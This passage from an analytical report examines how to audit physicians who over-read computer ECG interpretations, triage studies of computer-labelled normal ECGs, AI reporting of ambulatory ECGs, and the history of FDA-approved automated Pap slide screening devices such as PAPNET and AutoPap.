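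Larger studies show similar disagreement. In *CODE-II* (Abreu, Paixão and colleagues, 2025), several cardiologists read each of 8,475 Brazilian ECGs, choosing from 66 possible findings. They agreed completely on 74.4 percent of the ECGs, and a majority decided the rest. The busiest cardiologist, who read 8,368 of the ECGs, reported 92.4 percent of the final findings, but 17.9 percent of the findings this cardiologist reported were not among them. These figures overstate the cardiologist's accuracy because the cardiologist's own vote helped decide the final findings. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, three physicians' first readings matched on 71 percent of tracings.

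A single fallible second reader can badly distort the error-acceptance rate. Suppose, in the invented example, that the second reader spots all 1,200 real errors but also wrongly disputes 5 percent of the 8,800 correct machine reports. The audit then counts 1,640 machine errors, 440 of which are actually correct reports. Reader A, who correctly left those 440 reports alone, appears to have accepted 500 of the 1,640 errors, or 30.5 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent. The distortion grows as the computer improves, because there are fewer real errors and more correct reports to dispute.

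### An audit that could tell the readers apart

A workable audit needs randomly selected tracings, blinded readers and a way to settle disagreements. The hospital could audit each physician under review as follows.

1. Draw 800 of the physician's signed ECGs at random, including those signed without changes.
2. Have a second cardiologist read each tracing without the computer's text or the signed text. This cardiologist should have the clinical information and earlier tracings that the physician had.
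3. If the second reading differs in any important way from either text, have two more blinded cardiologists read the tracing, and let the majority decide. Send them 50 of the undisputed tracings as well, mixed in with the others, to look for errors that the computer and both cardiologists shared.
4. Compare the settled reading with the computer's text and the signed text, and calculate the error-acceptance and unnecessary-edit rates.

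The sample must contain enough machine errors, because only those count towards the error-acceptance rate. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95 percent confidence, an audit needs about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*² errors. This number is largest when *p* = 0.5, where a margin of ten percentage points requires 96 errors. If the computer misreads 12 percent of ECGs, as in the example, the hospital needs about 800 tracings to find that many.

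Readers A and B differ so much that 100 tracings each would probably be enough to tell them apart. Of about a dozen errors in those tracings, A would leave at most one uncorrected and B about eight. Real colleagues probably differ less. With 96 errors each, the audit would have about an 85 percent chance of distinguishing a physician who accepts 20 percent of the errors from one who accepts 40 percent.

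If experts disagree about as often as in the Brazilian and schoolchildren's studies, roughly 30 percent of the 800 tracings, or 240, will go to the two extra readers. Those readers will also read the 50 undisputed tracings, which adds 580 readings in total and brings the number to 1,380. This would take under ten hours at 25 seconds per reading, close to the pace in the UK study, or 46 hours at a more realistic two minutes for a full written reading. At Medicare's fee of about $8.35 per interpretation, the audit would cost roughly $11,500 per physician, or 14 percent of what the same fee would bring in for 10,000 ECGs. That is a lot to spend on every reader every year. For the cost of auditing one physician, a hospital could first estimate an overall rate from 800 tracings drawn from all its readers, then audit individuals only if the result was poor.

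The audit costs more when the software is accurate, because reviewers must read more tracings to find the same number of errors. *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* (Katoh, Yashima and colleagues, 2021) reports that Japanese cardiologists examined 50,000 consecutive check-up ECGs that physicians had already over-read and found inappropriate machine diagnoses on 1,108, or 2.2 percent. At that rate, the hospital would need about 4,300 tracings to find 96 errors, and the first blinded readings alone would cost $36,000.

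Audits can save money by selecting tracings that are likely to have been misread. The telehealth network that supplied the Brazilian ECGs already audits its readers, and Gomes used the rate of disagreement in those audits to evaluate the network's reporting system. Rigueira, Evangelista and colleagues report in *Optimizing ECG Audits* that ordinary samples from the network produce disagreement on about 12 percent of tracings. They used software to group similar tracings, then picked out those labelled with a disease but grouped with normal ones. Blinded readers disagreed with the original label on 39 percent of these.

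Evangelista, Rigueira and colleagues (2025) raised the figure to 58 percent in a follow-up, *From Signals to Graphs*, and claimed a fourfold gain over random sampling. The gain is probably smaller. The 58 percent is an average across four conditions that gives eight tracings in one the same weight as 43 in another. Counting every tracing equally gives 48 percent. The readers, senior cardiology students, also disagreed with 20 percent of the labels on typical cases, so a fairer estimate of the gain is a little over twofold. Targeted tracings are useful for teaching, but a hospital that used them to estimate a physician's error-acceptance rate would have to weight the results to reflect how rarely such tracings occur in ordinary work.

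Inserting errors into the computer readings is a supplement that takes less work. Thirty false statements spread over a physician's 10,000 ECGs would add only 0.3 percent to the workload and would hardly change how often the physician encounters a mistake. The estimated share of inserted errors caught would have a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points, which is still precise enough to identify a Reader B.

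None of this explains why a physician accepted an error. To find out, the hospital could give the physician the missed tracings again several months later, without the computer's text and mixed with others so that they don't stand out. A physician who misreads them again needs more training in ECGs. If the physician now reads most of them correctly, the computer's text probably caused the original misreadings.

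## When a computer's normal ECG goes without prompt physician review

An over-read usually comes too late to help a patient with chest pain, so the patient depends on the emergency physician's first look at the tracing. The American Heart Association recommends recording an ECG within ten minutes of arrival and having a clinician check it immediately for an ST-elevation heart attack. A nurse or technician records it at triage, where staff sort new patients by urgency, and takes it to a physician who is often busy with someone else. *In response to “Emergency physicians should interpret every triage ECG”* (Holmes, Winters and Bing, 2022) cites research in which a triage ECG interrupted another medical task 74 percent of the time. It adds that interruptions cause a substantial number of medical errors.

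Some researchers therefore propose that when the computer labels an ECG normal, the physician can wait to read it until seeing the patient, which may be hours later if the waiting room is full. At the Massachusetts hospital studied in *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG in Emergency Department Triage* (Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, 2023), the computer labels about 60 percent of triage ECGs borderline or abnormal, so the proposal would spare physicians from promptly reviewing the other 40 percent.

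### Four studies of computer-normal ECGs

Hughes, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms*, did a small study of whether ECGs that a computer reads as normal can safely go without prompt physician review. Three larger studies followed, and all four compared the computer's reading with a cardiologist's.

| Study | Computer-normal ECGs | Cardiologist disagreed | What happened to the patients |
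|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 222 | 13 (5.9%) | One ECG might have changed triage |
| Winters and colleagues | 989 | 184 (18.6%) | No emergency catheterisation; two later procedures |
| Deutsch and colleagues | 2,275 | 74 (3.3%) | No heart attack diagnosed during the visit |
| Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues | 1,051 | 14 (1.3%) | Two emergency referrals for catheterisation; one transfer to the resuscitation bay |

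Winters, Dhillon and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent cardiac outcomes in patients with normal electrocardiograms in the emergency department*, classed 60 of the 184 disagreements, or 6.1 percent of all the ECGs, as potentially significant. Most of the 60 involved the ST segment or T wave, and ten raised the possibility of poor blood supply to the heart. The hospital admitted 21 of these patients. None of the 989 patients had catheterisation, the procedure for finding and opening a blocked artery, within four hours of arrival. Two patients had procedures later. According to Scott and O'Brien's (2022) podcast summary, one received three stents in an old bypass graft, and the other, who already had a catheterisation booked, had bypass surgery. Winters and colleagues concluded that reviewing the ECG immediately would not have changed either patient's emergency care.

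Deutsch and colleagues included ECGs that the 12SL program called "otherwise normal", such as those whose only abnormality was a slow heartbeat. No cardiologist saw an ST-elevation heart attack on any of them, and 98.6 percent of the patients were not admitted. Deutsch and colleagues did not follow patients after the visit, so they would have missed a heart attack diagnosed elsewhere the next day.

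The results were less reassuring at a Quebec hospital. Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage*, recorded what emergency physicians did when they saw each ECG. Physicians disagreed with the computer's "normal" reading in 23 cases, and three patients (0.29 percent, or about one in 350) had a relevant change in their care. The researchers considered this a very low probability.

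None of these studies tested the proposal. In Massachusetts and Quebec, physicians saw the ECGs straight away, as usual, so the results can't show what would have happened to patients if that review had been delayed.

### How many rare misses a clean result can hide

A study that finds no missed heart attacks can still be too small to rule out a dangerous miss rate. If the true chance of a miss is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95 percent confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

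*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

For 989 patients, that is 0.30 percent, which matches the limit Winters and colleagues published. The last column below applies each rate to a hospital like the one in Massachusetts, which sees about 8,000 patients with chest pain a year. If the computer reads 40 percent of their ECGs as normal, 3,200 would go without prompt physician review.

| Normal ECGs with no misses | Highest compatible miss rate | Possible misses a year |
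|---|---|---|
| 222 | 1.3% (1 in 75) | 43 |
| 989 | 0.30% (1 in 330) | 10 |
| 2,275 | 0.13% (1 in 760) | 4 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.3 |

These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. But ruling out a miss rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 normal ECGs, many more than all four studies collected. The same limit applies to studies of neural networks. *Automatic triage of twelve-lead electrocardiograms using deep convolutional neural networks* reports that the network DELTAnet missed no ECG that required a change in care among 1,061 hospital patients, which is still compatible with a miss rate of about one in 350.

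Across the three larger studies combined, there were two emergency catheterisations in 4,315 patients, or about one in 2,200. With only two events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 18,000 to one in 600. The combined estimate is also rough because the studies included different patients and defined outcomes differently.

### Blocked arteries labelled normal

Critics of the proposal look back at the first ECGs of patients with proven blockages. A blockage doesn't always raise the ST segment enough to meet the standard criteria for a heart attack. It may instead make the T waves too broad and tall for the QRS complexes beside them, or raise the ST segment slightly in some leads and lower it in the opposite ones. Older programs were not designed to recognise many of these patterns.

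In *Four patients with chest pain and 'normal' ECG*, McLaren describes a study he led of 394 patients who had emergency treatment for a blocked or narrowed artery. The computer had labelled the first ECG normal or otherwise normal in 16 of them (4.1 percent). Emergency physicians recognised the problem in real time in six of the 16. Those six reached the catheterisation laboratory in an average of 80 minutes, compared with 238 minutes for the others. The six may have been the more obvious cases, so prompt review may not account for the whole difference. According to Kusterbeck in *Computer-Interpreted ECGs Sometimes Miss Acute Coronary Occlusion*, the study covered two urban teaching hospitals from 2016 to 2022. It left out patients whom doctors never treated as emergencies, who are more likely to have subtle ECGs.

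The delay can be much longer. In a set of teaching cases, McLaren (2022) describes a 50-year-old with chest pain on exertion whose ECG the computer labelled normal. The emergency team missed the signs of a blockage and waited for repeated blood tests. An angiogram 22 hours after arrival showed a main artery 99 percent blocked. By then the heart was pumping less strongly.

These findings are compatible with the reassuring studies because the researchers measured different things. McLaren's 4.1 percent is the share of treated heart attacks that began with a "normal" ECG, while the triage studies measured the share of "normal" ECGs that belonged to patients having a heart attack. Suppose 10,000 people have triage ECGs, 1 percent of them have a blocked artery, and the computer calls 4,000 of the ECGs normal. If it mislabels 4.1 percent of the 100 blockages as normal, about four of those 4,000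 patients, or one in 1,000, have a blockage. A study of 989 normal ECGs would then have a 37 percent chance of finding no blockages.

The same figures give a rough idea of how much work immediate review involves. If physicians recognise six in 16 of the mislabelled blockages, they must look at about 2,700 normal ECGs to catch one early. That would interrupt about 2,000 tasks, based on the figure that Holmes and colleagues cite. The reading itself would take under four hours at the speed reported by the physician Ken Grauer, who says in a comment on McLaren's cases that he needed less than five seconds to recognise each blockage. However, he was reading an article about dangerous ECGs, so he had reason to expect one.

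Prompt review gives the one patient an earlier chance to save heart muscle. The harm to other patients depends on how often an interruption leads to a serious mistake, which none of the triage studies measured. Until someone measures this, the evidence is too weak to justify delaying review for patients with chest pain. Clay Smith (2022) suggests in *Are Computer ECG Reads Better Than Emergency Physicians* that hospitals instead cut pop-up messages in their record systems.

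### When the cardiologist misses it too

The triage studies treated the cardiologist's reading as correct, but cardiologists can overlook the same subtle signs as the computer. Alexander Bracey, Pendell Meyers and Stephen Smith made this objection in a 2022 letter about the study by Winters and colleagues. According to Clay Smith's summary, they put the sensitivity for blocked arteries at 35 percent for computer readings and 49 percent for cardiologists' readings. At those rates, a cardiologist will often agree with a computer reading that has missed a blockage.

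McLaren's *Chest pain and computer 'normal' ECG* quotes the study's account of one of the Quebec patients, a 68-year-old woman with chest pain. The computer called her ECG normal. The cardiologist who reviewed it for the study without knowing her case also called it normal, so the computer was right if judged by that reading alone. But the emergency physician had noticed slight ST elevation. After a blood test showed heart damage, the hospital arranged emergency catheterisation, and her final diagnosis was an ST-elevation heart attack.

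The computer's readings may also have influenced the cardiologists. Deutsch and colleagues used the final readings that cardiologists entered during routine work. Those cardiologists did not know about the study, but the paper does not describe hiding the computer's text from them. If they could see it, their agreement with the computer was not fully independent.

McLaren argues that researchers should judge an ECG by what happened to the patient. The triage studies did this more than his criticism suggests, but the outcomes they checked depend on a doctor suspecting a blockage. Winters and colleagues mainly measured whether patients had catheterisation within four hours. By that measure, the 50-year-old who waited 22 hours would have counted as not needing an emergency procedure, because nobody had recognised the emergency. A better study would follow every patient for at least a month and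 have experts review all later angiograms and blood tests.

A neural network could recheck computer-normal ECGs and send only the suspicious ones to a physician. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”* (Karim, Helseth and colleagues, 2025) tested the Queen of Hearts network on 42 patients with blocked arteries who each had at least one ECG that an older program had called normal. The network reported a blockage on the first ECG of 34 patients (81 percent). Four of the ECGs labelled normal met the standard ST-elevation criteria, which the older programs were supposed to detect.

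The 81 percent figure is probably too optimistic for everyday use. Most of the cases came from Stephen Smith's teaching blog, and he had already recognised a blockage on at least one ECG from every patient. The network's manufacturer employs one of his co-authors. In the Swedish emergency departments described earlier, the same network found 52 percent of blockages. False alarms would be manageable if it kept the 97.7 percent specificity that Karim and colleagues cite, since physicians would see about 92 of every 4,000 normal ECGs instead of all 4,000. But nobody has shown that such a filter gets patients treated sooner. *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, a 2026 review, notes that the main international test of an AI model for blocked arteries did not examine this.

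### Replacing the technicians who read long recordings

Some heart-rhythm problems come and go, so patients wear a recorder for days or weeks. No physician has time to review all of the resulting ECG. Instead, software labels the recording, and a technician corrects the labels and chooses episodes for the physician's report. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural-network program called DeepRhythmAI could do the technician's job.

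The researchers used recordings from 14,606 American patients, averaging 14 days each. A group of 167 certified technicians had analysed the recordings with an older program during routine work between 2016 and 2019. The researchers ran DeepRhythmAI on the same data, then took a random sample of 5,235 short strips, mostly of rhythm events that the technicians, the AI or both had reported. Panels of heart specialists labelled every beat in these strips without knowing who had reported what. The critical arrhythmias were atrial fibrillation and certain other fast rhythms, long pauses, and complete block between the upper and lower chambers.

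| | DeepRhythmAI | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for critical arrhythmias | 98.6% | 80.3% |
| Missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients | 3.2 | 44.3 |
| False alarms per 1,000 days of recording | 12 | 5 |
| Reports of sustained ventricular tachycardia that were correct | 27.2% | 67.7% |

Ventricular tachycardia is a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm that starts in the ventricles. The AI found far more of it than the technicians did, but nearly three-quarters of the AI's reports of this rhythm were wrong. Across all critical arrhythmias, the AI raised a false alarm in about one recording in six, compared with one in 14 for the technicians. For every 1,000 patients, replacing the technicians with the AI would avoid about 41 missed diagnoses and add about 95 false alarms.

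That is a good trade-off if physicians reject the false alarms. The study did not test whether they would, because no physician used the AI's report to treat a patient. Physicians reviewing ordinary ECGs often fail to correct false reports of atrial fibrillation, though a short strip selected for review may be easier to judge.

The technicians' older software may also explain part of the gap between them and the AI. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the technicians might have done better with a different program, and nobody tested technicians working with DeepRhythmAI. The study could count a missed arrhythmia only if the other method had found it, so any that both missed remain unknown. Medicalgorithmics, the company that makes DeepRhythmAI, also made the recorders, and some of its staff contributed to the paper.

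Without the technician, the physician would confirm only the episodes that the AI selected, and no person would look at most of the recording. The physician could then miss an abnormal episode because the AI did not select it, as a Pap reviewer can miss abnormal cells when a machine picks the fields. Johnson and colleagues' results suggest that such misses would be rare, and much rarer than with the technicians they studied.

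### What regulators allow

The FDA (2025) cleared DeepRhythmAI on 27 May 2025 as software that lets "qualified healthcare professionals review and confirm the analytic result". Its results are advisory and are not meant to be the only basis for a diagnosis. Innolitics, which republishes FDA device records, has a further entry for DeepRhythmAI with the same restrictions.

This wording would let a hospital drop the technician, because a physician is a qualified professional, but it would not support sending out the AI's findings without professional review. It requires confirmation only of the result, so a physician could comply without looking at the rest of the recording. A separate record for the company's reporting platform, also republished by Innolitics, describes a more traditional arrangement in which a technician reviews the signal and publishes the report before a physician sees it.

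Some programmes keep the technician's review but drop the physician's over-read. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, the protocol for a British screening trial, describes an FDA-cleared and UK-approved algorithm that analyses recordings from a chest patch. The manufacturer's technicians classify its findings and send a report to the research team in Oxford. The team does not over-read the ECGs, and the protocol requires no further test to confirm atrial fibrillation, although the patient's own doctor may order one. The algorithm's approvals do not by themselves make this trial procedure standard practice.

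Consumer devices already notify people of an irregular pulse before a professional has looked at the data, but a notification is not a signed medical report. The FDA has allowed laboratories to report some Pap slides that no person has viewed, but the DeepRhythmAI clearance does not allow this for ECGs.

The triage proposal raises a different regulatory issue because a physician would still review every ECG, only later. The DeepRhythmAI clearance sets no deadline for review, and Medicare's payment rules do not require anyone to read an ECG within minutes. The ten-minute standard comes from the American Heart Association, whose recommendations are not law. A hospital that let ECGs wait when the computer read them as normal would mainly be going against professional advice.

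## Machines that re-checked or sorted Pap slides

In 1998, US laboratories gained permission to report some Pap slides as negative without anyone looking at them. Congress had passed a law in 1988 to tighten human screening because screeners were missing too many cancers.

### The laboratory scandals and the 1988 law

In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that laboratories were missing cervical cancers, and blamed excessive workloads, poor training and a lack of quality control. The reporter, Walt Bogdanich, won a Pulitzer Prize the next year for his series on faulty medical testing. A catalogue summary by the journalists' association IRE refers to "laboratory sweatshops" and says about one in four cancers went undetected. Low prices probably made matters worse. *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that some laboratories charged as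 little as $1 for a Pap smear to attract other business from doctors.

CMS's *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009), a proposed rule, describes the public outcry, the hearings in both houses of Congress in spring 1988 and the law that followed, CLIA. The detailed regulations did not follow until 1992. In the meantime, federal officials moved to bar a laboratory in Fullerton, California, from Medicare. Citing federal documents, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the laboratory had misdiagnosed about 19 percent of its Pap specimens and missed 27 precancers and one probable cancer.

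The current regulation on cytology (42 CFR 493.1274, eCFR) requires a pathologist to confirm every slide that a screener finds abnormal, from ASC-US upwards, and every slide with reactive or reparative changes. The laboratory must also have a pathologist or an experienced cytotechnologist rescreen at least 10 percent of negative cases before reporting those cases. It must draw them at random from its whole caseload and include patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. The 10 percent requirement covers only negatives read by cytotechnologists and their supervisors, not slides that a pathologist screens alone.

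After a patient is diagnosed with a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must also re-examine her normal slides from the previous five years, if it still has them. If it finds a discrepancy that affects her current care, it must issue a corrected report.

CLIA also required laboratories to test their screeners. Under the 1992 rules, each screener examines ten slides a year and needs 90 percent to pass. A screener who calls a high-grade lesion or a cancer negative loses five points in addition to the ten for a correct answer, so nine right answers and one such mistake give a failing score of 85. But CMS acknowledges that no testing programme had met the approval requirements by January 1994.

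Two consumer groups sued over the test because it allowed two hours for ten slides, or five an hour, while the rules let cytotechnologists screen patients' slides at an average of 12.5 an hour. CLIA required testing under normal working conditions as far as practicable. The agency proposed a faster test in 1995, received about 760 comments, almost all opposed, and withdrew the proposal in 2000 after an appeals court had given it the choice. Some objectors correctly pointed out that a test set contains far more abnormal slides than ordinary work. A good score therefore shows that a screener can recognise abnormal cells, but not that she still notices them after hours of normal slides.

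### Two machines for slides already called negative

Both machines that the FDA approved in 1995 worked on slides that a person had already screened in full. PAPNET showed laboratory staff pictures of suspicious cells, and AutoPap 300 QC selected whole slides for them to re-examine.

*The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*, a review, describes how PAPNET worked. After a cytotechnologist called a slide negative, the laboratory sent it to a central scanning site, where neural networks selected the fields that looked most suspicious. The site sent the laboratory images of these fields on a tape cassette or CD-ROM, and someone there reviewed them on a high-resolution monitor. The review also notes that PAPNET and AutoPap could have greatly improved the detection of missed abnormalities.

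According to FDA's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System* (1996), laboratories could use PAPNET only in addition to their standard quality control and the rescreening required by law. A PAPNET reviewer could still make a selection error or a recognition error, but the slide had already had a full manual screening, so the patient's result would be the same as without the machine.

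AutoPap 300 QC scored the slides that a cytotechnologist had classed as normal, without returning pictures of cells, and the laboratory rescreened those most likely to contain abnormalities. The FDA's *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996) limited the device to conventional smears that were satisfactory for reading, and did not allow it to replace the separate rescreening of high-risk patients' slides.

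The Gray Sheet's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc* reported when the company applied that the evidence for PAPNET included a trial of 12,052 samples from 10,003 patients at ten laboratories over 18 months. The FDA's notices for the two devices contain no detection figures. *A Review of Computational Methods for Cervical Cells Segmentation and Abnormality Classification* reports that PAPNET identified truly negative slides more accurately than conventional screening in comparative trials. This is an advantage in specificity, but laboratories pay for rescreening to find missed disease, which depends on sensitivity.

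### Why a ranked sample finds more than a random one

A random 10 percent of negative slides contains, on average, 10 percent of the missed abnormalities, so most misses go out as normal however good the rescreener is. A machine improves on this if it can push the missed abnormalities towards the top of its ranking. Let *q* be the share of negative slides that the laboratory rescreens and *c* the share of all the misses that fall among them. If the rescreener recognises abnormal cells equally well in both samples, the ranked sample finds

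*c* ÷ *q*

times as many misses as a random sample of the same size.

In an invented example, a laboratory has 10,000 slides that its cytotechnologists have called negative, but 100 of them contain an abnormality. A rescreener examines 1,000 of the slides and recognises 80 percent of the abnormalities on them.

| How the laboratory chooses the 1,000 slides | Misses among them | Misses found | Slides rescreened per miss found |
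|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 8 | 125 |
| Machine ranking, top tenth holds 30% of misses | 30 | 24 | 42 |
| Machine ranking, top tenth holds 50% of misses | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| Machine ranking, top tenth holds 70% of misses | 70 | 56 | 18 |

Even a mediocre ranking triples the number of misses found by rescreening the same number of slides. Rescreening all 10,000 slides would find 80 misses, but it would still take an average of 125 slides to find each one, as with the random sample. The real gain from ranking could be larger than the formula gives if rescreeners look harder at slides they know the machine has selected.

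A random sample, unlike a ranked one, shows how often a screener makes mistakes. The regulation requires laboratories to use the 10 percent review to judge each screener's performance and set their workload. A ranked sample is misleading here because it contains more misses than the screener's ordinary work, and nobody knows exactly how many more.

The random sample isn't very good at measuring a cytotechnologist's miss rate either. If a cytotechnologist calls 5,000 slides negative and a colleague rescreens a random 500 of them perfectly, the colleague would find about five misses at a miss rate of 1 percent and about ten at 2 percent, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To both protect patients and assess its staff, a laboratory would do better to keep a random sample and add a ranked one. The regulation still calls for random selection, and laboratories that use automated devices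 must also meet its other applicable requirements.

### Ranking slides before anyone looks

NeoPath, the maker of AutoPap, then adapted its machine to screen slides before any human review. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* distinguishes machines that do the primary screening without a cytotechnologist from interactive systems, in which the computer and the cytotechnologist depend on each other. That distinction is less clear-cut for AutoPap, which screened some slides alone and left the others to people.

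*Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors* describes a study in which the laboratory stained liquid-based slides as usual and loaded them into the AutoPap machine before a person had screened them. The machine's report labeled slides with a low probability of abnormality "no further review". It marked slides that needed a human screener "review" and ranked them from one to five, with one the most suspicious. Two other labels, "process review" and "rerun", covered slides without an ordinary ranking.

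beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, a copy of the FDA's approval of 5 May 1998, gives the proportions. AutoPap could identify up to 25 percent of successfully processed slides as needing no further review. It also had to identify at least 15 percent for a second manual review. A cytotechnologist therefore screened at least 75 of every 100 slides, and a second person looked again at 15 or more of the most suspicious.

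This saved less than 25 percent of the work. Without the machine, a laboratory would examine 100 slides once and about ten of them twice, for a total of about 110 examinations. With the machine, it would perform at least 90, a saving of up to 18 percent. If it also rescreened a random tenth of the negatives its cytotechnologists had read, the total would rise to about 97 and the saving would fall to 12 percent.

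The version of AutoPap approved in 1998 covered only conventional smears. AutoPap gained approval for SurePath liquid-based slides in 2001 and was later renamed FocalPoint, according to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*. The approval for slides made by the AutoCyte Prep method, as copied at PubAnnotation, gives the same proportions, up to 25 percent and at least 15 percent.

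### A rejection, a new trial and an approval

The FDA took seven months to approve AutoPap for quality control and 23 months to approve it for primary screening. A bad ranking in quality control wasted a rescreener's time and left earlier misses in place, but in primary screening it could lead a lab to report an abnormal slide as normal when a cytotechnologist would have caught the abnormality.

The FDA had explained its caution in *Points to Consider for Cervical Cytology Devices* (1994). American laboratories were reading more than 50 million Pap tests a year and calling about 2 million abnormal, so a drop of one percentage point in detection would mean roughly 20,000 more abnormal tests a year reported as normal. Companies whose devices read conventional smears could study old slides, but the FDA would treat such a study only as a test of feasibility.

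An FDA advisory panel recommended against AutoPap for primary screening in September 1996. It asked for more prospective studies comparing AutoPap with ordinary review by cytologists, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. In 1997 NeoPath presented data from about 31,500 slides and said they showed AutoPap was statistically "superior" to current practice in identifying a range of atypical smears, as Citeline's *In Brief* reported. In January 1998 the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions (The Gray Sheet's *NEOPATH AUTOPAP AUTOMATED PAP SMEAR ANALYZER RECOMMENDED FOR PRIMARY SCREENING*).

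*The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology* (1998) describes a trial in which laboratories first handled each slide in the normal way, with screening by a cytotechnologist and random rescreening of 10 percent. The researchers then ran the same slides through AutoPap, which put about a quarter in its lowest-ranking group, the slides it would have excluded from human review. People had already read every slide, which protected the patients and made the comparison fair. But because the cytotechnologists screened the slides before the machine sorted them, the trial could not show whether they would read differently if they knew that a machine had removed the least suspicious ones. They might become more alert because a larger share of the remaining slides is abnormal, or less careful with slides in the lowest of the five ranks.

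Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reported that the trial included more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. It reported that AutoPap was more accurate overall than current practice and reduced both missed abnormalities and false alarms. Neither the article nor the company's account gives the number of abnormal slides the machine put among the unviewed ones, which is the most important figure for that group.

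### How leaving slides unviewed could find more disease

The approval statement does not explain why the FDA accepted the no-review category. The FDA may have compared the whole arrangement with ordinary laboratory work, in which human screeners also missed disease. AutoPap could miss some abnormal slides in the quarter that no one viewed and still find more in total than ordinary screening, because it directed second reviews to the slides most likely to need them.

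Suppose 1,000 abnormal slides arrive at a laboratory. The cytotechnologist and the rescreener each recognise 80 percent of the abnormal slides they see. In ordinary practice, the rescreener checks a random tenth of the slides the cytotechnologist called negative. With AutoPap, she instead checks the top-ranked slides, which include 60 percent of the abnormal slides the cytotechnologist missed. These figures are assumed, not trial results.

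| | Ordinary practice | AutoPap, 5% of abnormal slides unviewed | AutoPap, 15% of abnormal slides unviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal slides nobody views | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Found at first screening | 800 | 760 | 680 |
| Found on rescreening | 16 | 91 | 82 |
| Total found | 816 | 851 | 762 |

On these assumptions, AutoPap does better as long as fewer than about 9 percent of the abnormal slides fall into the unviewed quarter. Random sorting would put 25 percent of them there. The better the cytotechnologists are at first screening, the fewer misses are left for the targeted rescreening to recover, and the harder it is to justify leaving any slides unviewed.

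A laboratory could also get the benefit of targeted rescreening without the loss if people viewed every slide and used the ranking only to choose which slides to review again. In the example, this would find 896 of the 1,000. So the argument for the no-review category is that it saves labour. That is still a serious argument, because tired screeners miss cells and laboratories could use the time saved for more second reviews.

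### The safeguards and a gap in them

The approval excluded slides that the laboratory had designated "high risk". This exclusion protects a woman with a history of precancer only if the laboratory knows her history, which usually depends on what her doctor wrote on the request form. The approval also required trained staff working under a qualified supervisor.

These limits are binding on laboratories because the eCFR text requires them to follow the manufacturer's instructions when they use automated or semi-automated screening devices. A cytology laboratory that let AutoPap clear high-risk slides would violate its operating conditions, whereas a hospital that ignores the warning on an ECG printout breaks no comparable federal rule.

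The 25 percent limit applies to how many slides go unviewed, regardless of how many of those are abnormal. A laboratory whose patients have more disease than the women in the trial will probably also have more abnormal slides in its lowest-ranked quarter.

As the regulation is worded, the 10 percent rescreening doesn't cover slides that the machine clears alone, because it applies to cases that a cytotechnologist or supervisor has interpreted as negative. The five-year look-back does cover them, because it applies to all of a patient's normal specimens, but it begins only after someone has found a high-grade lesion or cancer, which may be years too late for that patient. A laboratory could check the machine sooner by having someone read a random sample of the slides it cleared. If 1,000 of them contained no abnormality, the laboratory could be 95 percent confident that the true rate of abnormality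 among cleared slides was below about 0.3 percent, by the same rule that limits what the studies of computer-normal ECGs can show.

### PAPNET's failure and AutoPap's customers

PAPNET could find missed abnormalities, but it saved the laboratory no work. The laboratory still had to do the ordinary screening and the required rescreening, and someone also had to pay for shipping the slide, scanning it and reviewing the images. If 1 percent of negative slides contained an abnormality and PAPNET led the laboratory to half of them, it would take 200 PAPNET tests to find one. The extra expense was hard to justify to buyers when a Pap smear typically cost $20 to $50, and cost is the most likely reason PAPNET failed. A laboratory that bought AutoPap for primary screening, however, could recover some of the price in saved labour.

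BD eventually held both approvals. The FDA record for PAPNET gives a withdrawal date of 4 June 2009. AutoPap's entry in FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database shows no withdrawal and many later supplements, which is consistent with the device continuing under the FocalPoint name.

Dark Intelligence Group (1998), a trade newsletter, reported that SmithKline Beecham Clinical Laboratories and the health organisation Kaiser Permanente were contracting to buy AutoPap and planned to move all their Pap screening to it within two to four years. Together they handled about 6.9 million of the country's 55 million annual Pap smears. If they had carried out the plan and used the permission in full, up to 1.7 million slides a year could have been reported without a person viewing them.

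The true number was probably lower, because the approval excluded high-risk slides and counted only those the machine had processed successfully. The 25 percent was also a maximum, so a laboratory could use the rankings to choose slides for a second review and still have a person look at every slide. The purchase plans show demand for the machine, but they are weak evidence of how willing laboratories were to report a slide nobody had seen.

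## Screening only the fields that the machine selects

AutoPap let laboratories report some slides that nobody had looked at. With the ThinPrep Imaging System, a cytotechnologist looks at every slide but may see less than a fifth of it. The imager selects 22 fields of view, while a full manual review covers about 120, according to *Imaging System*, the device's label from its manufacturer, Cytyc.

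### The 22-field procedure

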